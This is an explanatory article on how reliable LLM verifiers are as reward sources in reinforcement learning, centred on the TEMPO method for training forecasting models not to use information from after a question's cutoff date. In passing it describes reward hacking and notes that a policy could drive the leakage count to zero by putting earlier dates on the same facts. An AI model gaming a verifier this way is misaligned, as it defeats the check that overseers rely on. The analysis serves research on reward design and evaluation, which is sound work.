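# Training a language model on another model's judgement of leakage: how reliable is the verifier?

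## What is an LLM verifier, and why train on its verdicts?

An LLM verifier is a large language model (LLM) that judges what a second language model writes, and its judgement sets the second model's reward in training. Researchers also call it a judge. The model being trained is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action. For a language model, the action is the next piece of text. A verifier is called external when it is a separate model from the policy.

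Developers use such verifiers to check qualities that no simple program can. One of these is whether an output is free of leakage, meaning that it neither contains nor uses information that the task forbids. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) train models to forecast past events without using information that became public later, and they name their reliance on an external LLM verifier as a limitation. A verdict affects the policy only through the reward, so the harm done by a wrong verdict depends on how the reward is calculated and used in training.

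### From a verdict to a changed model

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large body of text. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2026), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, point out that this objective favours probable text over correct text. Reinforcement learning changes the objective. The model writes its own responses, and a score for each whole response determines what it learns. One training step runs as follows:

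1. The policy receives a prompt and writes several outputs. Chance plays a part in the choice of each token, so the outputs differ.
2. The verifier scores each output, often with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. An algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that the better-scored outputs become more probable and the worse-scored ones less probable.
4. The next step starts with new prompts and the slightly altered policy.

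An LLM verifier may explain its verdict in writing, but in this scheme only the number enters the update, and a wrong number affects the update as much as a right one. Most methods also penalise the policy for drifting far from the model it started as. Srivastava and Aggarwal describe this penalty as a guard against gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward. Such gibberish is an extreme form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task.

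"Better-scored" needs a standard of comparison. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in several of the studies discussed below, takes the standard from the other outputs for the same prompt. For each output it computes an advantage:

advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If four outputs score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update makes the first two outputs more probable and the last two less probable, weighting all four equally. If only one output passes (1, 0, 0, 0), its advantage rises to +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each, so a rare success gets more weight than a common one. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to learning.

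Because the comparison is relative, an error on one output also affects the others. Suppose the verifier wrongly gave the third output in the first group a 1 instead of a 0. The scores are now 1, 1, 1, 0 and the advantages +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73. The bad output gains probability, the two good ones gain less than they should, and the remaining bad one loses more than it should. This error, rewarding an output that should fail, is called a false accept, and penalising an output that should pass is called a false reject.

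### Where the reward comes from

The oldest and simplest source of verdicts is a rule or program. *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard recipe, which DeepSeek made prominent with its R1-Zero model. A program extracts the final answer from the output, compares it with a reference answer, and assigns 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. For code, the program can run tests instead. A rule takes very little computation to apply and gives the same verdict every time. But it needs answers in a form that a program can check, and it makes mistakes when a correct answer can take many forms. If the reference is "8/5", for example, a plain comparison of characters would reject "1.6". A mathematical rule can convert fractions to decimals, but no such conversion exists for two sentences about a court case, so this style of training has stayed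 largely within mathematics and code.

An LLM verifier can judge whether the policy's answer matches a reference answer even when the two are written differently. It receives the question and both answers, and decides whether the answers mean the same thing. This still requires a reference for every training question. A moderately capable model may be enough, because it only has to recognise the answer in other words rather than work it out. Errors arise when the verifier misjudges whether the answers are equivalent, or when the reference is wrong and the verifier is instructed to trust it.

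Some tasks have no answer key, because the answer depends on the particular text. Examples are judging whether a summary is faithful, or whether an argument relies on events that had not yet happened. For these tasks, developers use an LLM verifier with no reference answer, which relies on its instructions and its own knowledge, and sometimes on a search tool. This source of verdicts is the easiest to set up, since it needs only a prompt. It is also the hardest to trust, because if the verifier's knowledge is wrong or missing on some point, nothing else in the training step reveals the mistake.

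A developer can also have an LLM label a set of outputs once, train a small classifier to predict those labels, and use the classifier's predictions as rewards. This closely resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which, as Srivastava and Aggarwal explain, a separate reward model learns to predict human preferences and is then used in place of human judges. In a variant called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, evaluations by other AI systems replace or supplement the human ones, at much lower cost. A small classifier takes little compute to run on each output, but it copies the labeller's mistakes and adds its own approximation errors. It also needs a labelled set that resembles what the policy will write. Because the policy changes during training while the labelled set stays the same, the classifier may end up scoring text unlike any it learned from.

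### A rule that taught a model to say nothing

One experiment on factual questions gives an idea of how much it can matter whether the verifier is a rule or an LLM. Wei, Yang and colleagues (*TruthRL*, 2026) trained a small Llama model from Meta to answer questions correctly or admit that it did not know. The reward was +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They tested the model on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions that come with retrieved web pages, and measured truthfulness as the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In one comparison they kept the training method the same and changed the verifier.

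| Training | Truthfulness | Wrong (%) | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 5.3 | 43.5 | 48.8 | 7.7 |
| Rule-based verifier | −3.6 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 96.4 |
| LLM verifier | 37.2 | 19.4 | 56.6 | 24.0 |

For the rule-based run, Wei and colleagues report only the truthfulness score, −3.6, and the rate of wrong answers, 3.6 per cent. These figures imply that, to within rounding, the model answered no questions correctly and declined to answer nearly all of them. It could answer nearly half the questions before training, so the paper's description of it as "overly conservative" is an understatement.

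The paper does not describe the rule, but the cause probably lies in how GRPO computes advantages. For example, the model might produce four outputs to one question: two correct answers in unexpected wording, one abstention and one wrong answer. An LLM verifier that recognises the correct answers gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and −1, so the correct answers each have an advantage of +0.90, the abstention −0.30 and the wrong answer −1.51. A strict rule that misses both correct answers gives −1, −1, 0 and −1, so the abstention has an advantage of +1.73 and every other output −0.58. The two false rejects make "I don't know" the only response that training encourages, when it would otherwise be mildly discouraged. Thousands of such groups would produce the collapse in the table.

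Wei and colleagues credit the LLM verifier with capturing partial correctness and subtle errors. Partial correctness seems a doubtful explanation, because the judge prompt they print allows only a 1 or a 0. Their worked example better fits a simpler explanation, that the judge can recognize a correct answer worded differently from the reference. Asked how often the singer Lizzo had won the Grammy for Album of the Year, the policy answered 0, while the reference was a full sentence stating that she had never won it but had two nominations. The LLM judge accepted the answer, which a string comparison would have failed.

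The result covers only one rule and one benchmark, so it doesn't show that rules are worse in general. The rule was also probably much stricter than it had to be, since it left the model with no correct answers. The gain from the LLM verifier seems reliable, at least as a measurement. When Wei and colleagues had two other LLMs grade the same model, its truthfulness scores were 35.6 and 39.7, close to the original 37.2.

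Zhou and colleagues list three drawbacks of using an LLM verifier. Training depends on the availability of a strong verifier. The reward is a model's output, which makes reward hacking possible. And the developer has to keep a second model in memory and query it throughout training. In their training runs, the policy writes 8 responses to each of 16 questions at every step, for 3,000 to 4,000 steps. With an LLM verifier, a run of that size would require roughly 400,000 to 500,000 verdicts, far too many for a person to read. Zhou and colleagues use these drawbacks to motivate a method that needs no verifier, so they have an interest in stressing them, but all three are plausible. They also assume that the verifier has a reference answer. Without one, training would depend even more on the verifier's own ability.

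### Leakage in a stock ranking

In forecasting, an answer key is not enough. The natural way to test a forecaster is to ask about the future and wait. Backtesting avoids the wait by asking about past events whose outcomes are already known. Each question has a cutoff date, and the model must reason as if it were that day, using only information available by then.

A problem arises when a model's training data extend past the cutoff date of the forecast. A model whose training data run to 2025 has very likely absorbed reports of what happened in 2020. If it uses them to "forecast" 2020 from a cutoff in 2019, that is temporal leakage, the use of information that became public only after the cutoff date. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) treats every question that resolved before the training data ended as open to this kind of recall, and defines the resulting inflation as the amount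 by which the backtest understates the error the model would have without leakage.

This kind of recall can be exact. In an example from *ExAnte* (2025), Claude 3.5 had to predict Apple's share price one year after a simulated date of 30 December 2021. It answered 129.93 dollars, which was correct to the cent. Recall can also appear as unexplained confidence. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports a model that gave a probability of about 0.97 that Amazon's capital spending would rise in the third quarter of 2020, with no financial information in the prompt. Spending did rise steeply that quarter.

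*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) describes a case in which a verifier caught only some of the leaks. A model playing an observer in December 2019 ranked healthcare companies, including the vaccine maker Moderna, by expected stock return. Its stated reasons included the COVID-19 outbreak, how Moderna's shares later performed and a vaccine announcement from January 2020. An LLM verifier without web search caught these three claims and had them removed. It missed two others: that Moderna was trading at about 100 dollars, and that there was a "vaccine development catalyst". Both relied on information from after the cutoff, but they read like ordinary market commentary and named no event that would reveal this.

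A leaking output or claim that the verifier passes is a missed leak. The two missed here affected the prediction. Zhang and colleagues weight each claim by how much it changes the prediction, and on that measure leaked claims still accounted for 30.5 per cent of the decision after the review, down from 55.7 per cent before it. The ranking scored a near-perfect 0.95, but the score fell to 0.85 when a verifier with web search blocked all the pandemic material, mainly because Dexcom dropped from second place to fourth. Nothing public in 2019 pointed to a surge in demand for glucose monitors, so the lower score better reflects what could have been predicted then.

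The opposite error is a false alarm, in which the verifier flags a clean output or claim as leaking. An observer in December 2019 could have known that Moderna's shares had recovered that year and that the laboratory supplier Bio-Techne had published its annual results in July. A verifier would raise a false alarm if it flagged the first fact because people now associate Moderna with vaccines. Zhang and colleagues evidently saw this risk in their legal forecasting task, since they instruct their verifier not to mark a background fact as leaked merely because it appears in later litigation.

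In their experiment, the verifier only filtered finished forecasts. When a verdict sets a reward, a missed leak becomes one kind of false accept, and a false alarm becomes one kind of false reject. Rewarding the remark about the 100-dollar share price makes similar remarks more likely in later outputs. Penalising the remark about the 2019 recovery teaches the policy to leave out evidence it was allowed to use.

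A rule can do part of this work, since a program can compare two dates. But the comparison requires knowing when a fact became public, and the date that the policy attaches to a claim may be missing or wrong. A developer also cannot write a fixed list of forbidden facts because, as Zhang and Stadie observe, whether a forecaster may use a fact depends on the question's cutoff date. Moderna's share price in mid-2020 is off limits for a forecast made in December 2019 but is valid evidence for one made in 2021. A backtest does supply one reference answer, the actual outcome, but it cannot be used to detect leakage because forecasts that leak tend to match it better than forecasts that do not.

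## How does TEMPO use a verifier to train leakage out of a model?

TEMPO uses an LLM and a program to detect leakage. The LLM judges when each fact became public, and the program compares that date with the cutoff. The policy's reward falls with the number of facts that became public after the cutoff. TEMPO stands for Temporal Enforcement via Mode-separated Policy Optimization, and the "modes" are two rewards, one for leakage and one for accuracy. Zhang and Stadie want the trained model to pick permissible evidence by itself, so that nobody has to filter its answers afterwards.

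### One training step

Each training question comes with a cutoff date and a known outcome. The prompt tells the policy to use nothing that became public after the cutoff and to answer in three parts: a list of factual claims, each with the date on which the fact was first announced; a paragraph of reasoning that cites the claims by number; and a prediction. One step covers eight questions and runs as follows:

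1. The policy writes 12 outputs for each question, 96 in all. Each output opens with free-form thinking, and the three parts follow in a fixed format.
2. A program reads the evidence list out of each output and removes duplicate claims.
3. The verifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, receives the claims in batches of up to 80, together with their declared dates and the cutoff. For each claim it returns a yes or no on whether the date is plausible and, if the answer is no, a corrected date.
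4. The program compares the corrected date, or the declared date if there was no correction, with the cutoff and counts the claims that fall after it.
5. The program turns the counts, and in some groups the accuracy of the predictions, into rewards, and GRPO updates the policy.

The LLM affects the verdict only in step 3, and everything after that is arithmetic. The policy also affects the verdict, since it chooses which claims to list and proposes the dates.

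The verifier's prompt contains rules of thumb for when information becomes public. Full-year company results appear in January or February of the following year, quarterly results one to two months after the quarter ends, share prices on the trading day, and court decisions on the day of release. In one output printed by Zhang and Stadie, a forecast with a cutoff of 1 December 2019 cited a full-year 2019 revenue figure from Halliburton, an oil services company. After verification, the figure's date was 21 January 2020, which is later than the cutoff, so the program counted it as a leak.

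This check misses several kinds of claim. The verifier has no search tool, so it relies on its rules and its own knowledge. It is instructed to correct only dates that are too early. A claim with no date counts as clean, which Zhang and Stadie admit may undercount leakage. The program takes claims only from the evidence list, so a fact that appears only in the thinking or the reasoning paragraph never reaches the verifier, although the policy is instructed not to introduce new facts in its reasoning.

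The verifier also doesn't check whether a claim is true, so its count can include invented facts. In another printed example, an untrained model had to rank five energy companies as of December 2019 and cited a closing price for each on 29 May 2020. Zhang and Stadie describe these as the exact prices, but they can't all be, because Chevron's shares rose least of the five by the model's figures and Chevron came first in the true ranking. The program correctly counted five claims dated after the cutoff, but the model had invented at least some of that information. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* instead defines leakage by its effect, as any difference between a model's forecast and that of an otherwise identical model trained without the later data. By that definition, a forecast can contain leakage even if every claim in its evidence list is permissible.

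### From counts to rewards

Let *t* be the cutoff date and *s\*ⱼ* the date of claim *j* after any correction. The leaked-claim count of an output is

n = number of claims *j* for which *s\*ⱼ* > *t*

and an output is clean if n = 0. The reward then depends on the whole group of 12 outputs to the same question.

If at least one output in the group has a flagged claim, the group is in leakage mode and each output receives

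leakage reward = exp(−0.5n)

This is 1 for an output with no flagged claims, 0.61 for one flagged claim, 0.37 for two and 0.22 for three, regardless of how accurate the prediction is.

If all 12 outputs are clean, the group is in performance mode. Each output then receives its accuracy score multiplied by three factors, each at most 1. The first falls if the reasoning leaves evidence uncited, the second if the list has fewer than eight items, and the third if the reasoning is shorter than 120 words. Zhang and Stadie added the last two factors after an earlier version of the training collapsed into short templates.

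A single flagged claim therefore changes the objective for all 12 outputs. If *q* is the probability that one output contains at least one flagged claim, and *G* is the number of outputs in the group, the probability that the whole group is clean is

(1 − q)^G

With 12 outputs per group and a *q* of 20 per cent, only 7 per cent of groups reach performance mode. The share rises to 28 per cent when *q* is 10 per cent, 54 per cent when *q* is 5 per cent and 89 per cent when *q* is 1 per cent. Training therefore deals mostly with leakage at first and shifts towards accuracy as flagged claims become rare, without a set schedule.

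This transition occurred in the training runs. When the newer policy learned to predict salaries, no groups were in performance mode at the start, more than half were by step 25, and 81 per cent were at the end of 211 steps. The older policy started training on stock rankings with 62.5 per cent of groups in performance mode and finished with all of them. The starting figures are rough, since they appear to come from a single batch of eight groups (62.5 per cent is five out of eight).

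### Eleven clean outputs and one flagged claim

Suppose that 11 of the 12 outputs are clean and one has a single flagged claim. The group is in leakage mode, with eleven rewards of 1 and one of 0.607, so the mean is 0.967. TEMPO uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of outputs and is 0.114 here. The flagged output's advantage is (0.607 − 0.967) ÷ 0.114, or about −3.2, and each clean output's is about +0.29.

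More flagged claims in the twelfth output would make no difference:

| Flagged claims in the twelfth output | Its reward | Group mean | Standard deviation | Its advantage | Advantage of each clean output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.967 | 0.114 | −3.18 | +0.29 |
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.947 | 0.182 | −3.18 | +0.29 |
| 5 | 0.082 | 0.924 | 0.265 | −3.18 | +0.29 |

If *d* is the gap between the clean reward and the flagged reward, the mean lies *d*/12 below the clean reward, and the flagged output lies 11*d*/12 below the mean. The sample standard deviation is *d*/√12. Dividing the flagged output's distance from the mean by this standard deviation cancels *d* and gives −11/√12, or −3.18, whatever the size of the penalty. The other common formula for the standard deviation, which divides by 12, gives −3.32, and *d* cancels there as well. A false alarm on the twelfth output would produce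 the same numbers.

The calculation leaves out some smaller terms: a bonus of up to 0.07 for clean outputs in leakage mode for citing their evidence and listing enough of it, a term that compares each reward with the batch average, and the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Including these terms can make the result vary somewhat with the number of flagged claims.

The cancellation comes from GRPO itself. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) describes the extreme case, a group of two outputs, in which normalisation preserves only which one scored higher. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains that a nearly unanimous group has a small standard deviation, and dividing by it inflates the advantages. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a remedy called Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. TEMPO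 keeps it. Without the division, the flagged output would get −0.36 for one flagged claim and −0.84 for five, so a more severe leak would be penalised more.

The graded reward still matters when several outputs have flagged claims, which is common early in training. If every output in a group leaks, the one with the fewest flagged claims gets the highest advantage, so the policy can improve before it produces a clean output. A pass-or-fail reward would give all of them the same score, and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

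### Why a gate and not a weighted sum

A simpler design would add the two rewards together, with a weight of *α* on leakage and 1 − *α* on performance. Zhang and Stadie reject it partly on principle, because a single leaked claim invalidates a backtest and no gain in accuracy should offset that. They also give two technical reasons. First, GRPO normalises the sum, so whichever reward varies more within the group dominates the advantages, and the leakage reward has little effect when prediction accuracy varies widely. Second, the two rewards can conflict, because outputs that leak often predict better.

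For example, suppose the weights are equal and the clean outputs have an accuracy score of 0.5. Each clean output gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. An output with one leaked claim and a perfect prediction gets 0.5 × 0.61 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.80, which is higher, so the update makes the leak more probable. Under the gate, the leaked output's advantage is −3.2 if it is the only one flagged.

A penalty above 1 per leaked claim would rule out such a trade, because the accuracy score never exceeds 1 and so no improvement in accuracy could make a leak worthwhile. Zhang and Stadie's argument that any finite penalty would leave room for the trade is therefore too strong. A very large penalty would act much like the gate, since it would dominate the standard deviation and shrink the differences in accuracy among the clean outputs to almost nothing. The gate's advantage is that it doesn't require finding the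 right weight.

Earlier versions don't settle the matter either. The first version used a weighted sum, with 80 to 95 per cent of the weight on leakage. The reported failure was that the model began giving vague evidence and malformed outputs, not that accuracy outweighed leakage. Later versions changed several things at once, so their better behaviour can't be credited to the gate alone.

### The alternative of filtering each answer

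TEMPO's closest competitor comes from the same research group. TimeSPEC, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, leaves the model as it is and filters its claims each time it answers. It was the method behind the stock ranking from which a verifier with web search removed all the pandemic material. It has five stages:

1. A generator searches the web for material from before the cutoff and drafts a forecast with its reasons.
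2. A supervisor examines each claim in the draft. Timeless facts such as definitions pass, and claims that state the outcome or its consequences fail. All other claims need a date, and a web search settles the doubtful ones.
3. If any claims fail, the model searches again and writes a second draft.
4. The supervisor checks the second draft in the same way.
5. A final model call writes the forecast from the question and the surviving claims alone.

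Zhang and colleagues tested TimeSPEC on 1,942 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes the models could have memorised. For Qwen3.5-35B, 13.1 per cent of the decision rested on leaked claims when retrieval was unsupervised, and TimeSPEC reduced this to 1.8 per cent. The reductions were proportionally similar for two other models, and accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

The filter has to run again for every question. By Zhang and Stadie's count, the full process takes five or more model calls and about ten searches, while a model trained with TEMPO needs one call and no searches. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method blocks leaked information without removing it from the model, and they suggest reinforcement learning as one way to address leakage at the source. TEMPO doesn't remove the later knowledge either, but it tries to train the model not to use it.

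### Results on stocks, salaries and court cases

Zhang and Stadie trained two open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family, Qwen3-30B-A3B and the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, separately on each of three tasks:

- **Stocks:** rank five companies from one sector by their return over six months. The test questions cover the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, a period outside the training data for this task.
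- **Salaries:** predict the average annual pay in a professional athlete's new contract. Training used American football, baseball and ice hockey, and the test used basketball.
- **Legal:** give the probability that the petitioner wins a US court case. The test cases are new but come from the same years as the training cases.

All the test outcomes were public before March 2025, so both models could have memorised them. The comparison methods are a prompt that states the cutoff, the same prompt with search results from before the cutoff, and TimeSPEC rebuilt around the Qwen models. Each cell below gives the percentage of claims flagged as leaked, then the task score from 0 to 1.

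| Task and model | Prompt only | Retrieval | TimeSPEC | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks, Qwen3 | 5.4 / 0.584 | 9.8 / 0.578 | 1.7 / 0.517 | 2.5 / 0.625 |
| Stocks, Qwen3.5 | 12.7 / 0.690 | 6.8 / 0.603 | 1.5 / 0.590 | 2.4 / 0.630 |
| Salaries, Qwen3 | 8.1 / 0.607 | 18.2 / 0.751 | 2.6 / 0.638 | 3.7 / 0.658 |
| Salaries, Qwen3.5 | 11.9 / 0.558 | 3.7 / 0.778 | 0.7 / 0.656 | 1.7 / 0.631 |
| Legal, Qwen3 | 2.2 / 0.757 | 3.2 / 0.875 | 0.1 / 0.824 | 0.7 / 0.804 |
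| Legal, Qwen3.5 | 2.1 / 0.675 | 4.0 / 0.890 | 0.8 / 0.811 | 0.6 / 0.741 |

With a prompt alone, between 2.1 and 12.7 per cent of claims leaked. After training with TEMPO, between 0.6 and 3.7 per cent did, as measured by the verifier that had set the training rewards. Retrieval made leakage worse in four of the six cases, because material from after the cutoff got past the date filter. Retrieval also produced the best scores on salaries and court cases, which Zhang and Stadie attribute to contamination.

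TimeSPEC leaked less than TEMPO in five of the six cases, and each method had the better task score in three. TEMPO's clearer advantages are that it costs less and ties its reasoning more closely to the evidence. On stocks and salaries, the trained models cited 91 to 99 per cent of the evidence they listed, against 71 to 76 per cent with TimeSPEC. TEMPO raised the task score by 6 to 13 per cent over the prompt alone in five cases, but on the stock ranking with Qwen3.5 the score fell from 0.690 to 0.630. Zhang and Stadie attribute the untrained model's higher score to leaked information, which is plausible because nearly 13 per cent of that model's claims were flagged.

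The averages understate the remaining leakage. After training, 15 of the 100 stock forecasts from Qwen3 and 16 of those from Qwen3.5 still contained at least one flagged claim, down from 27 and 54. If one leaked claim invalidates a backtest, which is the argument for the gate, about one forecast in six still fails. Qwen3 ended its stock training with every group clean, so what it learned apparently did not fully carry over to a new period.

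The legal results are weaker than they look in the table. On a separate set of questions that Zhang and Stadie used to monitor training, the legal leakage rate rose from 1.6 to 1.7 per cent for Qwen3 and from 2.3 to 2.8 per cent for Qwen3.5. The legal score is 1 minus the squared error of the predicted probability, so a forecaster who always answered 50 per cent would score 0.75. The Qwen3.5 model trained with TEMPO scored slightly less, at 0.741.

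Zhang and Stadie tested the models without TEMPO training on a control set of questions whose answers became known only after the models' training data ended, to see how well they do with no memory of the outcome. The verifier flagged at most 0.7 per cent of claims there, which they take as its rate of false alarms. TEMPO's scores on the main test were 14 to 45 per cent above the control scores. They read this as proof of genuine prediction, but some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty, because the two sets contain different questions. The salary control, for instance, has only 26 deals and no basketball.

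The leakage rates also depend heavily on the measure used. In their earlier evaluation, Zhang and colleagues used web search to settle doubtful dates and weighted each claim by its influence on the forecast. For Qwen3.5-35B with a prompt alone, they found leakage of 26.0 per cent on stocks, 58.5 per cent on salaries and 11.7 per cent on court cases. TimeSPEC still left 12.2, 12.8 and 5.9 per cent, compared with 1.5, 0.7 and 0.8 per cent on TEMPO's measure. These results are not directly comparable, because the question sets and the TimeSPEC set-ups differ, and weighting by influence raises the rate whenever leaked claims influence the forecast more than clean ones. The rates of 0.6 to 3.7 per cent are best used to compare methods on the same measure, since another reasonable measure could put all of them much higher.

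### What the convergence theorem assumes

Zhang and Stadie also offer a proof that training reduces leakage. Let *V* be the expected number of leaked claims in an output, *V*₀ its value before training and *V*ₖ its value after *k* steps. Their strongest result is the bound

expected Vₖ ≤ (1 − αηγμ)ᵏ V₀ + LηB² ÷ (2αγμ)

Here *α* is the minimum share of groups in leakage mode, not the weight in the earlier example. The step size is *η*, and *γ* measures how well the leakage updates line up with the direction that reduces *V*. *L* limits how sharply the slope of *V* can change, *B* limits the size of the updates, and *μ* comes from an assumption explained below. The first term shrinks by a constant factor at every step. The second does not shrink with further training, so the theorem guarantees that leakage will come close to zero, but not that it will reach zero. The second term also grows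 as *α* gets smaller, so the guarantee is looser when leaks are rare.

The proof makes some routine assumptions, such as smooth functions and updates of limited size. Two others concern the model more directly. The policy must be flexible enough to change the probability of each number of leaked claims independently of the rest. The slope of *V* must also stay steep while leakage is substantial, which rules out training that gets stuck halfway. This second requirement is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, with constant *μ*. Nobody has proved that it holds for a large language model, but Zhang and Stadie argue that it is natural here and point out that all six training runs ended near zero leakage.

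The theorem's result applies to leakage in the ordinary sense only if the verifier's count of leaked claims is correct. This is the most important assumption, because *V* is the expected value of that count, which also sets the reward. A claim is counted only if its date, after the verifier's check, falls past the cutoff, and the theorem doesn't account for errors in those dates. If the verifier accepted every declared date, the policy could bring *V* to zero by putting earlier dates on the same facts.

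Zhang and Stadie conclude by listing three limits of their approach: it "relies on an external LLM verifier during training", and it needs open-weight models and dated training data. They claim that "within these constraints it enables trustworthy LLM backtesting", but do not say how accurate the verifier would have to be for that to hold.

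## How often do LLM judges get leakage wrong?

LLM judges appear to raise few false alarms about temporal leakage, but how many leaks they miss is much less certain. When Zhang and Stadie ran TEMPO's verifier on forecasts whose outcomes the models could not have memorised, it flagged between 0.0 and 0.7 per cent of claims. This test cannot reveal missed leaks. Zhang and colleagues do not report a miss rate measured against human labels for the checker behind their results. Their comparisons suggest that a check without web search can leave between a fifth and four fifths of the leakage in place. If TEMPO's verifier missed half of all leaks, a measured leakage rate of 2.5 per cent would mean a true rate of about 3.7 per cent, after allowing for false alarms.

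### Why the date of a fact is hard to judge

To detect temporal leakage, a verifier has to establish when the public could first have known a fact. Zhang and colleagues define this as the earliest date on which the fact was public or could be derived from public information. An error in that date changes the verdict only if it puts the claim on the wrong side of the cutoff, so the difficult claims are those dated close to the cutoff.

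One of their legal examples shows how the cutoff can determine whether a misdated claim is caught. The question was whether Joyce Hargress would win her appeal over disability benefits, and the cutoff was 29 December 2017. The model's evidence included the claim that the court had decided the case on 11 January 2018, but the actual ruling came on 27 February. The checker left this claim and four others about the ruling with January dates, but still correctly flagged all five. Four failed automatically because they described the outcome or its consequences, and the claim about 11 January failed because that date was also after the cutoff. If the cutoff had been 1 February, a check based only on dates, like TEMPO's, would have passed all five.

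Vague dates cause a similar problem. In another example, the model had to predict Kevin Durant's next basketball contract as of 23 June 2019, a week before he signed it. It stated the terms of the deal and attributed them to reports from "late June 2019", which could be before or after the cutoff. A checker without web search passed the claim, although the claim gave away the answer and accounted for about 22 per cent of the decision.

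A developer can decide in advance how to treat claims with vague or missing dates. In their evaluation, Zhang and colleagues replace a vague date with the last day it could refer to, so "2023" becomes 31 December 2023. This catches more leaks but causes false alarms. If the cutoff is in October 2023, for example, a fact from March 2023 that the model dates only to "2023" counts as a leak. TEMPO has the opposite bias, since it treats a claim with no date as clean.

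In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) instruct their judge to accept a statement that an event was scheduled if the schedule was public by the cutoff, but to reject a statement that the event had taken place. With a cutoff in 2019, the judge should accept "Tokyo will host the next summer Olympics" and reject "Tokyo hosted the Olympics in 2021". A judge that looked only at the topic would treat both statements alike and get one wrong.

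An invented fact has no publication date, and methods differ on how to count it. Ding and colleagues check whether each claim has support from before or after the cutoff, and they count a claim with neither as inaccurate but not leaked. TEMPO counts any invented fact with a late enough date as leaked. The same output could therefore have a high leakage rate under TEMPO and a rate of zero under Ding and colleagues' method.

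### False alarms where memory cannot leak

The simplest way to look for false alarms is a control set. Zhang and Stadie built one for each task from outcomes published after February 2026 and ran both untrained models on it. The percentages of claims that the verifier flagged were:

| Control questions | Number | Qwen3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 100 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Salaries | 26 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
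| Legal | 90 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Zhang and Stadie assume that every flag here is verifier noise. If so, the false-alarm rate is very low, but some of the figures are based on only a few flags. For example, if each salary forecast listed about ten claims, 0.6 per cent would be one or two claims in total.

The control questions may also be easier to judge than the main test. Qwen3's knowledge ends in about March 2025, almost a year before the control cutoffs, so most of what it can cite clearly predates them. On the main test, the models' knowledge covers events on both sides of the cutoff, so they can make many more borderline claims. The false-alarm rate could be higher there, and at least one of the printed examples looks like a false alarm.

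In that example, a model trained with TEMPO had to predict a contract for the basketball player Patty Mills, with a cutoff of 2 August 2021. One of its ten claims was that Mills was 33 during that summer's free agency period. The verifier dated this claim to his birthday, 11 August, and the program counted it as a leak, which gave the forecast a leakage rate of 10 per cent. Zhang and Stadie defend the verdict by saying that his age could not be determined until his birthday. But anyone who knew his date of birth could have worked it out years earlier, and Zhang and colleagues count as public any fact that people can derive from public information. In the TimeSPEC forecast for the same question, the claim that Mills would turn 33 in August 2021 passed as clean.

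In one legal example, the verifier counted what are almost certainly inventions as leaks. The question concerned *Luther v. Berryhill*, another dispute over disability benefits, and had a cutoff of 4 June 2018. The untrained model claimed that a district court in Minnesota had ruled against Luther on 29 June, that the Eighth Circuit had affirmed the ruling in August, and that she had petitioned the Supreme Court in October. The verifier counted all three claims. But Luther won, and evidence retrieved for the same question shows that her case was in the Ninth Circuit, which reversed the denial of benefits. Zhang and Stadie describe the claims as knowledge of what actually happened, and conclude that this leaked knowledge made the forecast worse. The model seems instead to have made up the defeats and then relied on them.

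Penalising invented claims as leakage distorts the measurement, even though a forecaster should not invent evidence either, because a high leakage rate can then reflect invention as well as memory. Zhang and colleagues also attribute the few flags on their own control set to invention, since the models sometimes made up announcements and dated them after the cutoff.

### False alarms or real leaks from retrieval?

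Zhang and colleagues used a much larger control set of 827 yes-or-no questions and three forecasters: Qwen3.5, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The figures below are percentages of the decision that rested on flagged claims, while TEMPO's are percentages of claims, so the two are not directly comparable.

| Method | Qwen3.5 | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
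| Prompt only | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| LLM check without search | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Date-filtered retrieval | 16.7 | 17.0 | 18.5 |
| TimeSPEC | 3.7 | 2.7 | 4.2 |

Without retrieval, the rates are close to zero. With retrieval, they rise to about 17 per cent, even though the search tool returned only pages dated before the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues argue that these must be real leaks from the retrieved pages, because the models could not have memorised the outcomes. They blame unreliable page dates and pages that publishers edited later.

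The argument rules out memory as the source of the flagged claims, but the checker may still have flagged some of them wrongly. Retrieval supplies recent material, much of it probably close to the cutoff, where a small dating error can change the verdict. Assigning vague dates to the end of the period they cover would add false alarms.

Even so, a large share of the flags are probably correct. Some of the control questions come from continuously updated sources such as Yahoo Finance and Wikipedia, where a page with an old date can show new figures. Retrieval also let later material through in the main experiments. In the Durant example, it returned a statement that he had signed on 7 July, two weeks after the cutoff. But we can't tell from the control rates alone how much of the 17 per cent is leakage rather than error.

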